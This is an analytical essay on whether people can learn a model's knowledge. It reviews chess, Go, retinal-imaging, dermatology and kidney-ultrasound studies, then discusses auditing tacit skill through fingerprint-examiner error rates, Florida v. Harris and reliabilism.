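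So people could explain the individual plans, but not the concept that was supposed to connect them. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The player may have grasped the connection without being able to state it, had a rough verbal rule, or calculated two of the new positions well. Schut and colleagues asked players to summarise their thinking, but do not report asking for a rule that covered several puzzles. They could have asked players to sort new puzzles by concept and then explain the sorting. Other researchers cannot compare each player's reasons with their moves because the individual answers remain private.

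The preprint also describes a concept that a player apparently failed to learn. The player found the pawn advance g4 in the first phase but missed 18.a4, a pawn advance on the other side of the board, after the lesson. If both moves express the same concept, the player seems to have been able to use it before the lesson but not after. It is at least as likely that the second puzzle was harder, or that the player solved the first for reasons unrelated to the concept. Each test had four puzzles per concept, so one such puzzle changes the score by 25 percentage points.

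### Human concepts inside a chess network

These concepts may be hard to describe partly because of where in the network Schut and colleagues looked. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for six textbook concepts at different depths of another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead through possible moves. The concepts included control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where pawns protect a knight).

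They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a layer's activations as input, to separate positions that show a concept from those that do not. One of their three kinds of probe adapts Schut and colleagues' method. In the early layers, the best probes were up to about 85% accurate. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network drifts towards "alien" representations as it gets closer to choosing a move. Their results support a weaker claim, because a human concept could become harder to detect without a new, nonhuman one replacing it. A late layer has to help select a move and may no longer need a full description of the board, so a concept could fade because the network has finished using it. The concept could also survive in a form that these probes cannot detect. *Acquisition of chess knowledge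 in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human concepts from AlphaZero's trained network, although it had never seen a human game.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The probes, which were trained on ordinary chess, did worse there, and the researchers take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the drops in their results range from about 1 to 12 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from the probes rather than the network, but the network also plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. What people learned from such a network might work only in familiar kinds of position.

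### Engine ideas in professional play

Players also learn from engines without anyone analysing activations. Schut and colleagues point to Sadler and Regan's book *Game Changer* (2019), which analyses recurring ideas in AlphaZero's games, including how it advances the pawns at the edges of the board. A player can state such an idea in a sentence and still need a lot of skill to know when to use it. In 2022, González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta examined whether human players were adopting AlphaZero's ideas, but Schut and colleagues still consider the question open.

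Much more evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it used KataGo, a superhuman engine, to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than if they had played the engine's choice.

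The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The first move to depart from a known sequence was on average 0.61 worse than other moves on the study's index of quality before the engines, and 0.09 worse afterwards. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar improvement after the release of a Go engine, based on 749,190 professional moves. The improvement was largest early in the game, and players' moves came closer to the engine's suggestions.

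Shin and colleagues found several signs that players had not simply memorised the engines' moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though by move 21 nearly every game has become a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent had departed from the engine's recommended line.

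These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but memory could still explain part of the improvement. A player can memorise an engine's second choice as well as its first. Go players also memorise corner sequences, which recur even when the whole-board position is new. The analysis also doesn't show whether professionals could explain their better moves. They discuss games with one another, so they probably told each other some of what they learned from engines.

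*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) examines what players need to see in order to learn. AlphaGo's games showed players only its moves. In October 2017, players gained access to Leela Zero, a free engine they could run on any position. It displayed the moves it was considering, an estimated chance of winning for each, and the continuation it expected. The study covers 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020, and measures how much worse each was than Leela Zero's choice. On average, a human move lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by 3.52 percentage points.

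This gap barely narrowed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory but narrowed markedly after Leela Zero appeared. Nearly all the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves. In the middle of the game, where positions are complicated and rarely repeat, professionals played about as far from the engine's standard as before.

The timing alone is weak evidence, because players may have needed more than a year to learn from AlphaGo's games. Shin and colleagues therefore used South Korea's military service, which kept some male players away from AI programs for 18 to 24 months. Only players with access to the programs improved significantly after Leela Zero's release, which makes a general improvement across the profession a less likely explanation. However, military service also takes players away from practice and colleagues, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the engines.

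Shin and colleagues say that players learned from seeing the AI's "reasoning processes". Leela Zero showed these as numbers and sequences of moves, without reasons in words. Players could also try a move and watch the estimate change, which they could not do with a record of AlphaGo's games. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study saw AlphaZero's continuations but could not try out alternatives, which Schut and colleagues suggest allowing in future work.

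All of this research on Go uses an engine to judge players' moves, and the Korean study used the same program that players could study with. A player who adopted Leela Zero's habits would appear to improve even where those habits were mistaken. Strong Go engines do have flaws, and people have learned to beat them by exploiting one. The measure also does not show whether a player found a move unaided. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier version of the work, used it to study a match in which a professional had cheated with an AI's help.

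## What have clinicians learned from image classifiers?

Medical images often allow a better standard than an engine's choice of move, because the patient's record contains the right answer.

The most thorough experiment of this kind uses a task that doctors don't need to perform, which is identifying a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists cannot do this, but neural networks can. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 for a network trained on about 1.8 million photographs. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 0.93 with 173,819 photographs and a tool that let doctors build a network without writing code. Sex is a convenient label for such research because most collections of medical images include it.

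Nobody knew which features these networks used, and some may be invisible to people. Korot and colleagues also tried their network on 714 photographs that eye specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. It classified 77% of them correctly, compared with 86.5% of the good ones. They suggest that the network responds to slight variations in brightness that people probably cannot distinguish. If so, people could not learn that part of the network's ability through practice. But a photograph too poor for diagnosis can still show some of the larger blood vessels, so the result doesn't prove that the network used features people can't see.

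### From pictures to measurements

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what such a network had learned and then teach it to people. They took a network that could already classify everyday pictures and retrained it to identify sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. They left out diseased eyes so that the network could not rely on diseases more common in one sex. On new photographs, its AUC was 0.658 for a public collection and 0.728 for one from a Vancouver hospital. A second network, trained with the sex labels shuffled, did no better than chance.

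The researchers then used two methods to visualise what the network was doing. One produced heat maps of the areas that contributed most to each answer. Those areas were mainly the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the blood vessels, and to some extent the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision. A heat map shows where the useful information is but not what it is, so a bright patch over the optic disc could reflect the disc's size, colour or outline.

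The other method alters a photograph until the network classifies it more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained tube-like structures resembling thick blood vessels. Their optic discs also became sharper, while those in the "female" versions faded.

Delavari and colleagues formed two general ideas from these pictures, that men have more prominent blood vessels and that they have more prominent optic discs. They turned these ideas into 14 predictions that software could test by measuring photographs, for example that men's vessels have more branches. They accept that this step was subjective, and compare it to the way scientists get ideas from observing nature. The value of the predictions depends on whether they hold for photographs that were not used to form them.

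They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and reported that nine held. (Ten of the published results pass the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers did not retest one, which concerned vessels near the fovea.) They then retested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held. The table shows these five and one that failed. Each effect size is the difference between the average male and female eye, divided by the spread within each sex.

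| Prediction about male eyes | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
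| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |

The second set of photographs was clearly worth having, because the finding of a larger optic disc failed there. It had looked like one of the safest findings in the first set, where such a difference would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The surviving effects shrank, most of them to about a third of their original size. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers retest only their best results, but the difference in the number of branches shrank more than that would usually explain, so the two sets may have differed in some other way.

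The last two of the five, vessel length and vessel coverage, are less secure. The published figures match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is reasonable for directional predictions, but both findings would fail the more common two-sided test. Some patients also contributed photographs of both eyes, which the tests treated as independent even though a person's two eyes tend to be alike.

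These results are about retinas and don't show that the network uses the five features, because Delavari and colleagues did not check whether its output changes when the features change. This matters little for knowledge extraction, since a true fact about eyes is useful however it was found. It matters more for oversight, since a person who knows these features may still not know why the network produced a particular output.

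It is also uncertain how much of this was machine-unique knowledge. Yamashita and colleagues had already compared about 40 measurements chosen from clinical knowledge, and found sex differences in the vessels, the optic disc and the area around it. According to Korot and colleagues, a simple statistical model using such measurements reached an AUC of 0.78, although with only 111 photographs. The success of the earlier networks had prompted that search, so their contribution may have been to show that there were differences to find.

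### Fifteen minutes of teaching

Delavari and colleagues next recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. On each trial, participants saw a man's retina beside a woman's and tried to pick the man's. They judged 100 pairs without feedback, took a lesson of about 15 minutes, and then repeated the test, again without feedback.

The lesson began with a short presentation that described the features in words and illustrated them. Participants learned, for instance, that the ring around the optic disc tends to be brighter in women. They then practised on 50 pairs of pictures, and after each choice the screen highlighted the correct one.

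Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists chose correctly in 51.6% of pairs and the novices in 52.0%, which is consistent with guessing. Afterwards, they scored 65.9% and 66.2%. Unlike the grandmasters' scores, these measure whether the answers were correct. A gain of 14 percentage points in groups of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Delavari and colleagues report an effect size of about 2.6 for the ophthalmologists, which is easy to overrate because a d-prime of that size would be enormous. This effect size compares the average gain with the differences between people's scores, which were small. It shows that the ophthalmologists improved reliably as a group, but they still chose the wrong eye in about a third of pairs.

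Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. People who were better at recognising unfamiliar objects in general also did not improve more than others. Delavari and colleagues compare this with the sexing of day-old chicks, where novices quickly matched professionals once researchers had pointed out a simple feature. In both tasks, finding the feature may be hard and learning to see it fairly easy.

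During practice, the ophthalmologists got 74.3% of pairs right and the novices 80.2%, well above either group's score on the test a few minutes later. The reason is unclear, but feedback may have helped people keep applying the features consistently, and the practice pairs may have been clearer examples than the test pairs.

The experiment also doesn't show which part of the lesson worked. Finding out would require one group that only heard the descriptions and another that only practised. Hegdé's subjects needed far more than 50 trials to learn from feedback alone, so practice without descriptions might have achieved little here, but the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion. The final test came right after the lesson, so the scores don't show whether anyone would have remembered the features a week later.

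### How much did people learn?

Delavari and colleagues point out that the participants ended up level with the network, which they consider consistent with people having adopted all the knowledge taken from it. To check this, we can convert every score to d-prime. As the AUC is equivalent to a forced-choice score, the same formula works for people and networks:

d′ = √2 × z(forced-choice score or AUC)

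The factor of √2 accounts for the extra information an observer gets from seeing two pictures instead of one.

| Observer | Score | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before the lesson | 51.6% | 0.06 |
| Novices before the lesson | 52.0% | 0.07 |
| Ophthalmologists after the lesson | 65.9% | 0.58 |
| Novices after the lesson | 66.2% | 0.59 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network, public photographs | AUC 0.658 | 0.58 |
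| Delavari and colleagues' network, Vancouver photographs | AUC 0.728 | 0.86 |
| Korot and colleagues' network | AUC 0.93 | 2.09 |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | AUC 0.97 | 2.66 |

People matched the network's result on the public photographs and reached about two-thirds of its d-prime on the Vancouver ones. They reached only 22% to 28% of the d-prime of the two stronger networks, which had easier conditions in some respects. But when Korot and colleagues tested their network on photographs from an eye hospital, many of which showed diseased eyes, its hit and false-alarm rates gave a d-prime of about 1.58, still well over twice what people achieved after the lesson.

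The small network was probably weak because it had so few photographs to learn from. *Learning from small data* (Berk, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) used a similar amount of data and reached an AUC of only 0.72, even after combining several networks. So the experiment shows that people can match a poor classifier of retinas. It doesn't show whether they could learn what a very good one has learned, which matters more for knowledge extraction.

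Equal scores also don't show that people learned the same things as the network, because two observers can each be right about 66% of pairs and still disagree about many of them. Delavari and colleagues did not compare answers pair by pair, so nobody knows whether the participants and the network made the same mistakes.

### Was any of the skill tacit?

In this study, the researchers wrote the features down and measured them before they taught anyone, so the participants began with explicit knowledge. The study is therefore not a clear example of people absorbing a model's knowledge directly, though it is sometimes taken as one. It is harder to tell whether the participants also gained anything beyond that explicit knowledge.

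The effect sizes allow a rough check. If a person could measure one feature perfectly and used nothing else, her d-prime would equal that feature's effect size. The strongest feature in the larger set, the number of points where vessels meet or end, would give her 58% in forced choice. If all five features were independent and she combined them in the best possible way, her d-prime would be the square root of the sum of their squares:

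√(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.55

That corresponds to about 65% correct. But the features are not independent, because an eye with more branches usually has more meeting points and a greater total vessel length. If we count these three as one feature, the best score drops to about 62%.

The participants scored 66% by eye. Perhaps the practice trials taught them something that the presentation did not mention, which would be a good candidate for tacit skill. Or the test pairs may simply have been easier than the 400 photographs. In the first set of 100 photographs, the number of branches alone would have been enough to get about 78% of pairs right. But Delavari and colleagues do not specify which photographs they used for the pairs, and the effect sizes are only estimates, so we can't tell from this calculation which explanation is right. Measuring the five features in the test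 pairs would help a lot, as would asking the participants what they had looked for.

In the same group's next study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), the researchers trained networks to tell sex from photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes, and reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the central retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers hypothesize that diabetes may damage the eyes of men and women differently, but the study did not get as far as testing or teaching this. The earlier study was at the same stage when it had 14 untested predictions. Nine of those failed when tested, which is a good reason to wait for measurements before teaching the new idea to doctors.

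### A clue that dermatologists could name

In the retinal work, researchers had to discover what the highlighted areas contained. Interpretation was easier in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) because the highlighted area contained something dermatologists already understood.

Tschandl and colleagues' network sorted pictures of pigmented skin lesions into seven classes. Earlier work had shown that such networks were much better than people at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, which are scaly patches that are caused by sunlight and can turn into cancer. The researchers made heat maps for all the training pictures and compared how strongly the lesion and the skin around it contributed to the network's answers. The ratio of the surrounding skin's contribution to the lesion's averaged 0.48 when the network predicted an actinic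 keratosis or a related early cancer, and 0.32 when it predicted anything else.

They concluded that the useful clue was sun damage in the surrounding skin. Years of sunlight cause these keratoses, so the skin around them is always damaged, while the skin around other lesions may not be. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler write in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, a separate account of the work, that people probably miss the clue because they focus on the lesion and ignore what seems irrelevant.

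To test whether people could use sun-damaged skin as a diagnostic clue, researchers gave a 30-minute introductory lecture to fourth-year medical students with no training in skin cancer detection. The students then diagnosed 25 pictures, six of which showed keratoses or the related cancer. The lecturer told them about the clue, and they repeated the test. The 189 students who answered more than half of the questions improved from 32.5% to 47.3% on the keratoses, and from 55.2% to 59.1% overall.

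The average student recognised about one more keratosis out of six, which accounts for nearly all of the overall gain. The other scores hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, because if students had simply started to answer "keratosis" more often, we would expect them to lose some answers that they had previously got right. But they could also have replaced other wrong answers with "keratosis", which wouldn't change their scores. Tschandl and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate (how often students wrongly diagnosed a keratosis) before and after, so we can't calculate d-prime.

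The design is also weaker than the retinal study's because the students saw the same 25 pictures twice in one session and had just heard the lecturer single out one of the seven diagnoses. Some would probably have changed their answers after just a second look or a reminder to consider keratoses. A group that repeated the test after hearing about an irrelevant clue would have shown how much of the gain came from these effects.

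The network may also have learned something less useful than sun damage. Some of the pictures came from a practice in Queensland, where patients typically have sun-damaged skin, and others from a hospital in Vienna. If keratoses were more common in the Queensland pictures, any background detail that showed where a picture was taken would have helped the network. Tschandl and colleagues argue that the background can be a legitimate clue here, and the medical reason for it is convincing. However, that reason came from dermatologists, after the heat maps drew their attention to the surrounding skin.

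This is about the least tacit skill a person could learn from a model. The clue can be stated in a sentence, other people can check it, and there is already a medical explanation for why it works. A lecturer taught it in one remark, but students who had been told what to look for still missed more than half of the keratoses.

### A nurse who began to anticipate the model

A case from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, comes closer to tacit learning because nobody set out to teach anything. Kwong and colleagues described it in *When the Model Trains You* (2024), and the hospital summarised it in *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*.

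Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner, runs a clinic for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Most cases clear up without treatment, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. Rickard assesses their ultrasounds and helps decide who should have a nuclear scan, an invasive test that uses a radioactive tracer. She also oversaw a model that predicts from ultrasounds which kidneys are obstructed, and eventually found she could anticipate how it would classify an image. Over three years, the proportion of children she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

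The researchers call this "induced belief revision" and describe two forms. In one, a clinician develops an unconscious intuition while collecting and labelling data for a model. In the other, she sees the model's inputs and outputs so often that she begins to predict its answers for new cases. SickKids attributes Rickard's improvement directly to her exposure to the model.

The evidence for that is thin. It consists of a change in how often one clinician ordered a test and her impression that she could predict the model. SickKids does not mention testing whether she could predict the model's answers to new pictures, or comparing her with a colleague who worked in the same clinic without seeing the model. It also does not say whether any child who skipped a scan turned out to need surgery, so we cannot tell whether her judgment improved or she just became less cautious.

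*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper about the same model, suggests other explanations. It describes two trials in which researchers recorded the model's predictions for new patients while the clinical team was supposed not to see them. In the first, 45 of 150 patients (30%) had an obstruction. In the second, only 28 of 202 (14%) did, and fewer kidneys were severely swollen. A clinic that sees milder cases needs fewer scans, whether or not anyone there has learned from a model. It is unclear how closely these trials overlap with the three years in question, and some of the later patients may have had surgery after the data were collected, but the mix of patients evidently changed.

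The model changed too. Its AUC was 0.90 on its original data but fell to 0.50 in the first silent trial, where it flagged every kidney as obstructed. This happened largely because the new pictures were in a different file format. After Kwong and colleagues corrected the problem, the AUC rose to about 0.85, and it was about 0.91 in the second trial. Anyone who had learned to imitate the faulty version would have ordered more scans, so if Rickard learned from the model's answers, she must have learned mainly from the working versions.

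The model's training labels also complicate the interpretation. A kidney counted as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery, which depended on clinicians' decisions. Someone who works in the clinic, prepares its data and sees which children go on to surgery could learn the same pattern directly from the cases. She would then agree with the model because both had learned from the same source. This is close to what the researchers mean by the first form of belief revision, and we cannot tell from the fall in scans whether this or the second form occurred.

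We also don't know that the skill was tacit. SickKids uses the word "unconscious", but does not report that anyone asked Rickard what she looked for. She already assessed the degree of swelling and other visible signs, and the model's display includes a heat map of the areas that most affected its answer. She may have learned to pay attention to particular parts of the image and been able to say which ones.

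Researchers could run a better, inexpensive test by showing Rickard and comparable colleagues new ultrasound pictures and asking them to predict both the model's answer and whether the child needed surgery. If Rickard predicted the model's answers better than her colleagues did, particularly in cases where the model was wrong, ordinary experience would not easily explain the difference. Asking for her reasons at the same time would show how much of the skill she could put into words.

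The researchers call the effect a bias even though they think it helped patients, because a clinician who absorbs a model's judgments without noticing may also absorb its mistakes. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, physicians given a wrong AI classification of patients mostly failed to correct it from the outcomes they saw.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) tested learning from exposure in a more controlled experiment, in which novices practised diagnosing cancer. One group had a model's help with the first 15 cases, and another had none. Everyone then diagnosed 15 more cases without help. The first group was slightly better calibrated on these, with an average score of −0.066 compared with −0.093 for the group that had no help (closer to zero is better). A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. A third group, whose help had contained less information, did no better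 than the group that had none.

So people can learn something from working alongside a model without being told what to learn, and what they learn lasts at least until the next few cases. While the novices had the model's help, their diagnoses departed from its answers much more when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not just copying it and must have been using some other source of information about the cases. It is therefore hard to say how much of their later skill came from the model, and we can't tell from the calibration scores whether they could have explained that skill.

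## Can a skill without stated reasons be audited?

A hospital that wanted to rely on Rickard's judgment of kidney scans would need to know how good it is and where it fails, but not how much of it came from the model. An auditor could show her scans from patients whose outcomes are already known and count her mistakes. He could also ask why she called a particular kidney obstructed, then check whether her reasons are true and support her conclusion. If her skill is tacit, he can still count her mistakes, but he has no reasons to check.

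Stated reasons matter because a person can score well by relying on the wrong cues. Suppose someone who practises on the skin pictures from Queensland and Vienna unknowingly learns to use signs of where each was taken, such as the lighting. If the place happens to predict the diagnosis, she will do well on any test that uses pictures from the same two places. If she could say that she goes by the lighting, the auditor would know not to trust her at a third clinic. If she can't, he can alter the lighting in some pictures and see whether her answers change. But he has to suspect the lighting first, and her skill may depend on something nobody has thought of.

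### What a clean record establishes

If a person's true error rate is p, she will get n independent cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the highest error rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
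|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) gives the figures for 10 and 100 cases in its 2016 report on forensic science. It argues that juries should hear the upper bound on the error rate, because "no errors in 100 tests" sounds like an error rate of zero. An upper bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases with no mistakes, or about 4,700 with one.

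An auditor who wants to know whether someone catches a model's errors needs far more cases, because only the cases the model gets wrong are informative. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, 3,000 random cases contain about 30 errors. A checker who catches all 30 could still miss nearly 10% of such errors in the long run. Lowering that bound to 3% requires the checker to catch all of 100 errors, which takes about 10,000 cases with known answers. The auditor could save work by collecting errors that people have already found, but those may be the easiest to notice.

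Even a large test can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a test of 3,000 cases, yet a model that handles a million cases a year would produce it about 100 times.

The bound also holds only for cases like those in the test. The kidney model in Toronto failed on pictures in a new file format, and testing it on more pictures in the old format would not have revealed the problem. A person might cope better with a new format, but an auditor who doesn't know what that person relies on can't predict which changes will lead to mistakes.

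Testing people's skill also requires knowing the right answers. For photographs of eyes, patients' records supply them. But if people are meant to check a model on questions that only the model can answer, there are no independent answers to score them against. Scoring them against the model's own answers would hide every error they share with the model.

### Fingerprint examiners

Courts have relied on trained judgment of this kind for over a century. A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, the often smudged or partial mark left at a crime scene, with a print taken from a known person under controlled conditions. She can point to features such as a ridge that splits in two, so her skill is only partly tacit. But examiners have lacked an agreed rule for how much similarity is enough. PCAST treats the procedure as a black box inside the examiner's head and concludes that only tests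 of examiners' results can show whether it works, and that experience, certification and professional consensus are no substitute.

For a long time nobody properly tested how often fingerprint examiners make mistakes. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in 11 million, because the agency had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. This assumes that every mistake comes to light.

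The error that most changed fingerprint examination followed the 2004 bombing of commuter trains in Madrid. An FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon, and the FBI held Mayfield for two weeks. Reviewers could partly reconstruct what went wrong because the examiner had marked seven points on the latent print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's. Auditing an examiner's reasons can explain a particular error in this way, which counting errors cannot do. The FBI has since introduced blind verification for some comparisons, in which a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first one's conclusion. It also requires examiners to document their analysis of the latent print before they see the known one.

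The first large test was *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011). It was a black box study, which the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ) describes as measuring the accuracy of examiners' conclusions without considering how they reached them. Each of the 169 practising examiners received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs whose true sources the researchers knew. The researchers made the mismatched pairs difficult by searching a database of 58 million people for prints that resembled the latent ones.

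The examiners declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of mismatched prints, a false positive rate of 0.1%. In 7.5% of comparisons of matching prints, they wrongly concluded that the prints came from different sources, and 85% of examiners made this error at least once.

These rates depend on whether inconclusive comparisons are counted. Ulery and colleagues included the 455 comparisons of mismatched prints in which examiners reached no conclusion. PCAST excluded them because prosecutors normally use fingerprint evidence only when an examiner has reached a conclusion. That gives 6 errors in 3,628, or 0.17%, with an upper bound of 1 in 306. PCAST gives the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and ten false matches in 1,000 tests. Its error rate is 1% across all tests but 100% across those that reached a conclusion.

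PCAST found only one other well-designed test, run by the Miami-Dade police. Examiners made 42 false matches in 995 conclusions, 25 times the rate in the other test, and the upper bound on the rate was 1 in 18. The researchers thought that 35 of the 42 were probably clerical slips. PCAST objects to removing errors after the results are in, but even without those 35 the upper bound is 1 in 73. Two tests of the same profession can therefore produce very different error rates, depending on who takes part and which prints they see.

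Errors also cluster in certain kinds of cases. Four of the five latent prints that led to false matches in the 2011 study came from galvanised metal that technicians had treated with glue fumes and grey powder. Such prints made up 18% of the latent prints in mismatched pairs. If examiners saw all the prints about equally often, the false positive rate was at least 0.5% for these prints and at most 0.06% for the rest. An overall rate of 0.1% would mislead a court in a case about a print on galvanised metal.

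The study also provides little information about any one examiner. Each saw 33 mismatched pairs on average, and for an examiner who made no errors on 33 such pairs, the upper bound on the error rate is still almost 9%.

One examiner made most of the false matches in a successor study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), which tested 156 examiners on prints from a newer and larger database. False matches made up 0.2% of the responses to mismatched pairs, or nearly 0.3% of the definite conclusions. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) puts the number of responses to mismatched pairs at 11,394, so there were roughly 20 false matches. Treating all those responses as independent would give a reassuringly narrow bound on the error rate, but leaving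 out that one examiner would more than halve the rate. The average is therefore too low for that examiner and too high for the rest as a group.

Examiners also differ in how readily they commit to a conclusion. In the 2011 study, some reached a conclusion on 15% of the matching pairs and others on 64%. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute disagreements between examiners to implicit individual decision thresholds. D-prime separates this kind of leaning from ability. Tests can therefore reveal something about an examiner's judgment that she has never put into words.

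No two examiners made the same false match in either study, so blind verification would probably catch most such errors. It would help less with missed matches, because some pairs mislead many people. If examiners' mistakes were independent, two of them would both wrongly rule out the same matching pair 0.3% of the time, but Ulery and colleagues estimate the true figure at 0.85%. Asking a second person is still a good way to check a judgment that nobody can explain, though it works less well if both people learned from the same model.

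### A drug dog in Florida

A drug-detection dog can't explain its alerts, so courts have to decide what other evidence would show that they are reliable. The US Supreme Court considered this in *Florida v. Harris* (2013, reproduced on FindLaw). A police officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and a dog called Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. Aldo alerted to the truck again at a later stop, and the officer found nothing of interest.

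Florida's highest court had ruled that the police must produce records of the dog's performance in the field, including how often he had alerted when there were no drugs. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. If a dog walks past a car that contains drugs, the officer usually doesn't search it and never learns of the mistake. If a dog alerts to an empty car, he may have correctly smelled drugs that were there earlier. In a controlled test, the people in charge know where the drugs are, so the Court held that such tests are the better measure of a dog's reliability. PCAST later gave much the same reason for refusing to infer fingerprint examiners' error rates from casework.

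However, the Court demanded less of the tests than PCAST does. According to his training logs, Aldo always found the hidden drugs and performed "satisfactorily", the higher of two grades. But a dog that alerts everywhere would also find all the drugs. The exercises included places without drugs, but the opinion gives no false-alarm rate. Harris's lawyers also asked whether the handler had known where the drugs were and could have cued the dog, which is a serious problem in any such test. The Court did not consider this because they had not raised it at trial. Defendants may still challenge a dog's training, its test results or the circumstances of a particular alert.

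The lower standard is easier to defend because an alert has to establish only a "fair probability" that a search will turn up evidence, and the search then produces something anyone can inspect. A person with a tacit skill could play a similar part in oversight by flagging scans for a second look, where a false alarm takes up some time. But if she overrules the model and nobody looks again, her unexplained judgment is the only safeguard.

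### Is reliability enough?

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief can be justified if the person who holds it can't give reasons for it. Alvin Goldman argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that it can. On his view, called reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, unless the person has another reliable process available that would have made her give the belief up. She doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. This fits ordinary perception well, because a small child is surely justified in believing that her mother has come in, although she doesn't know how she recognises faces. On this view, a learner who can tell men's eyes from women's but can't say how can also be justified in her judgments.

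Laurence BonJour replied in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) with the case of Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks Norman is nevertheless irrational to hold this belief, since as far as he can tell it came from nowhere. If that is right, reliability is not enough, and a person also needs some reason to think her belief is likely to be true.

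Goldman and other reliabilists have several answers. One is that Norman arguably ought to be suspicious of a belief that appears from nowhere, and his failure to be suspicious may be what troubles us. Goldman later suggested that people judge such cases by comparing them with familiar good and bad ways of forming beliefs, and that clairvoyance resembles the bad ones. This may explain our reaction to Norman without showing that it is mistaken. BonJour's supporters can also point out that many people still see a problem when the power is less disreputable, such as an unexplained sense of temperature.

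Unlike Norman, an auditor has to tell a patient, a court or a regulator why they should accept someone else's judgment. On Goldman's theory, that judgment may have been justified before anyone tested it, but the auditor cannot truthfully call the process reliable without evidence. BonJour's objection is much weaker once that evidence exists. If Norman had located the President correctly 3,000 times under controlled conditions, he would have an excellent reason to trust his next belief, even though he still couldn't say where it came from. On either view, the auditor therefore has reason to test the process.

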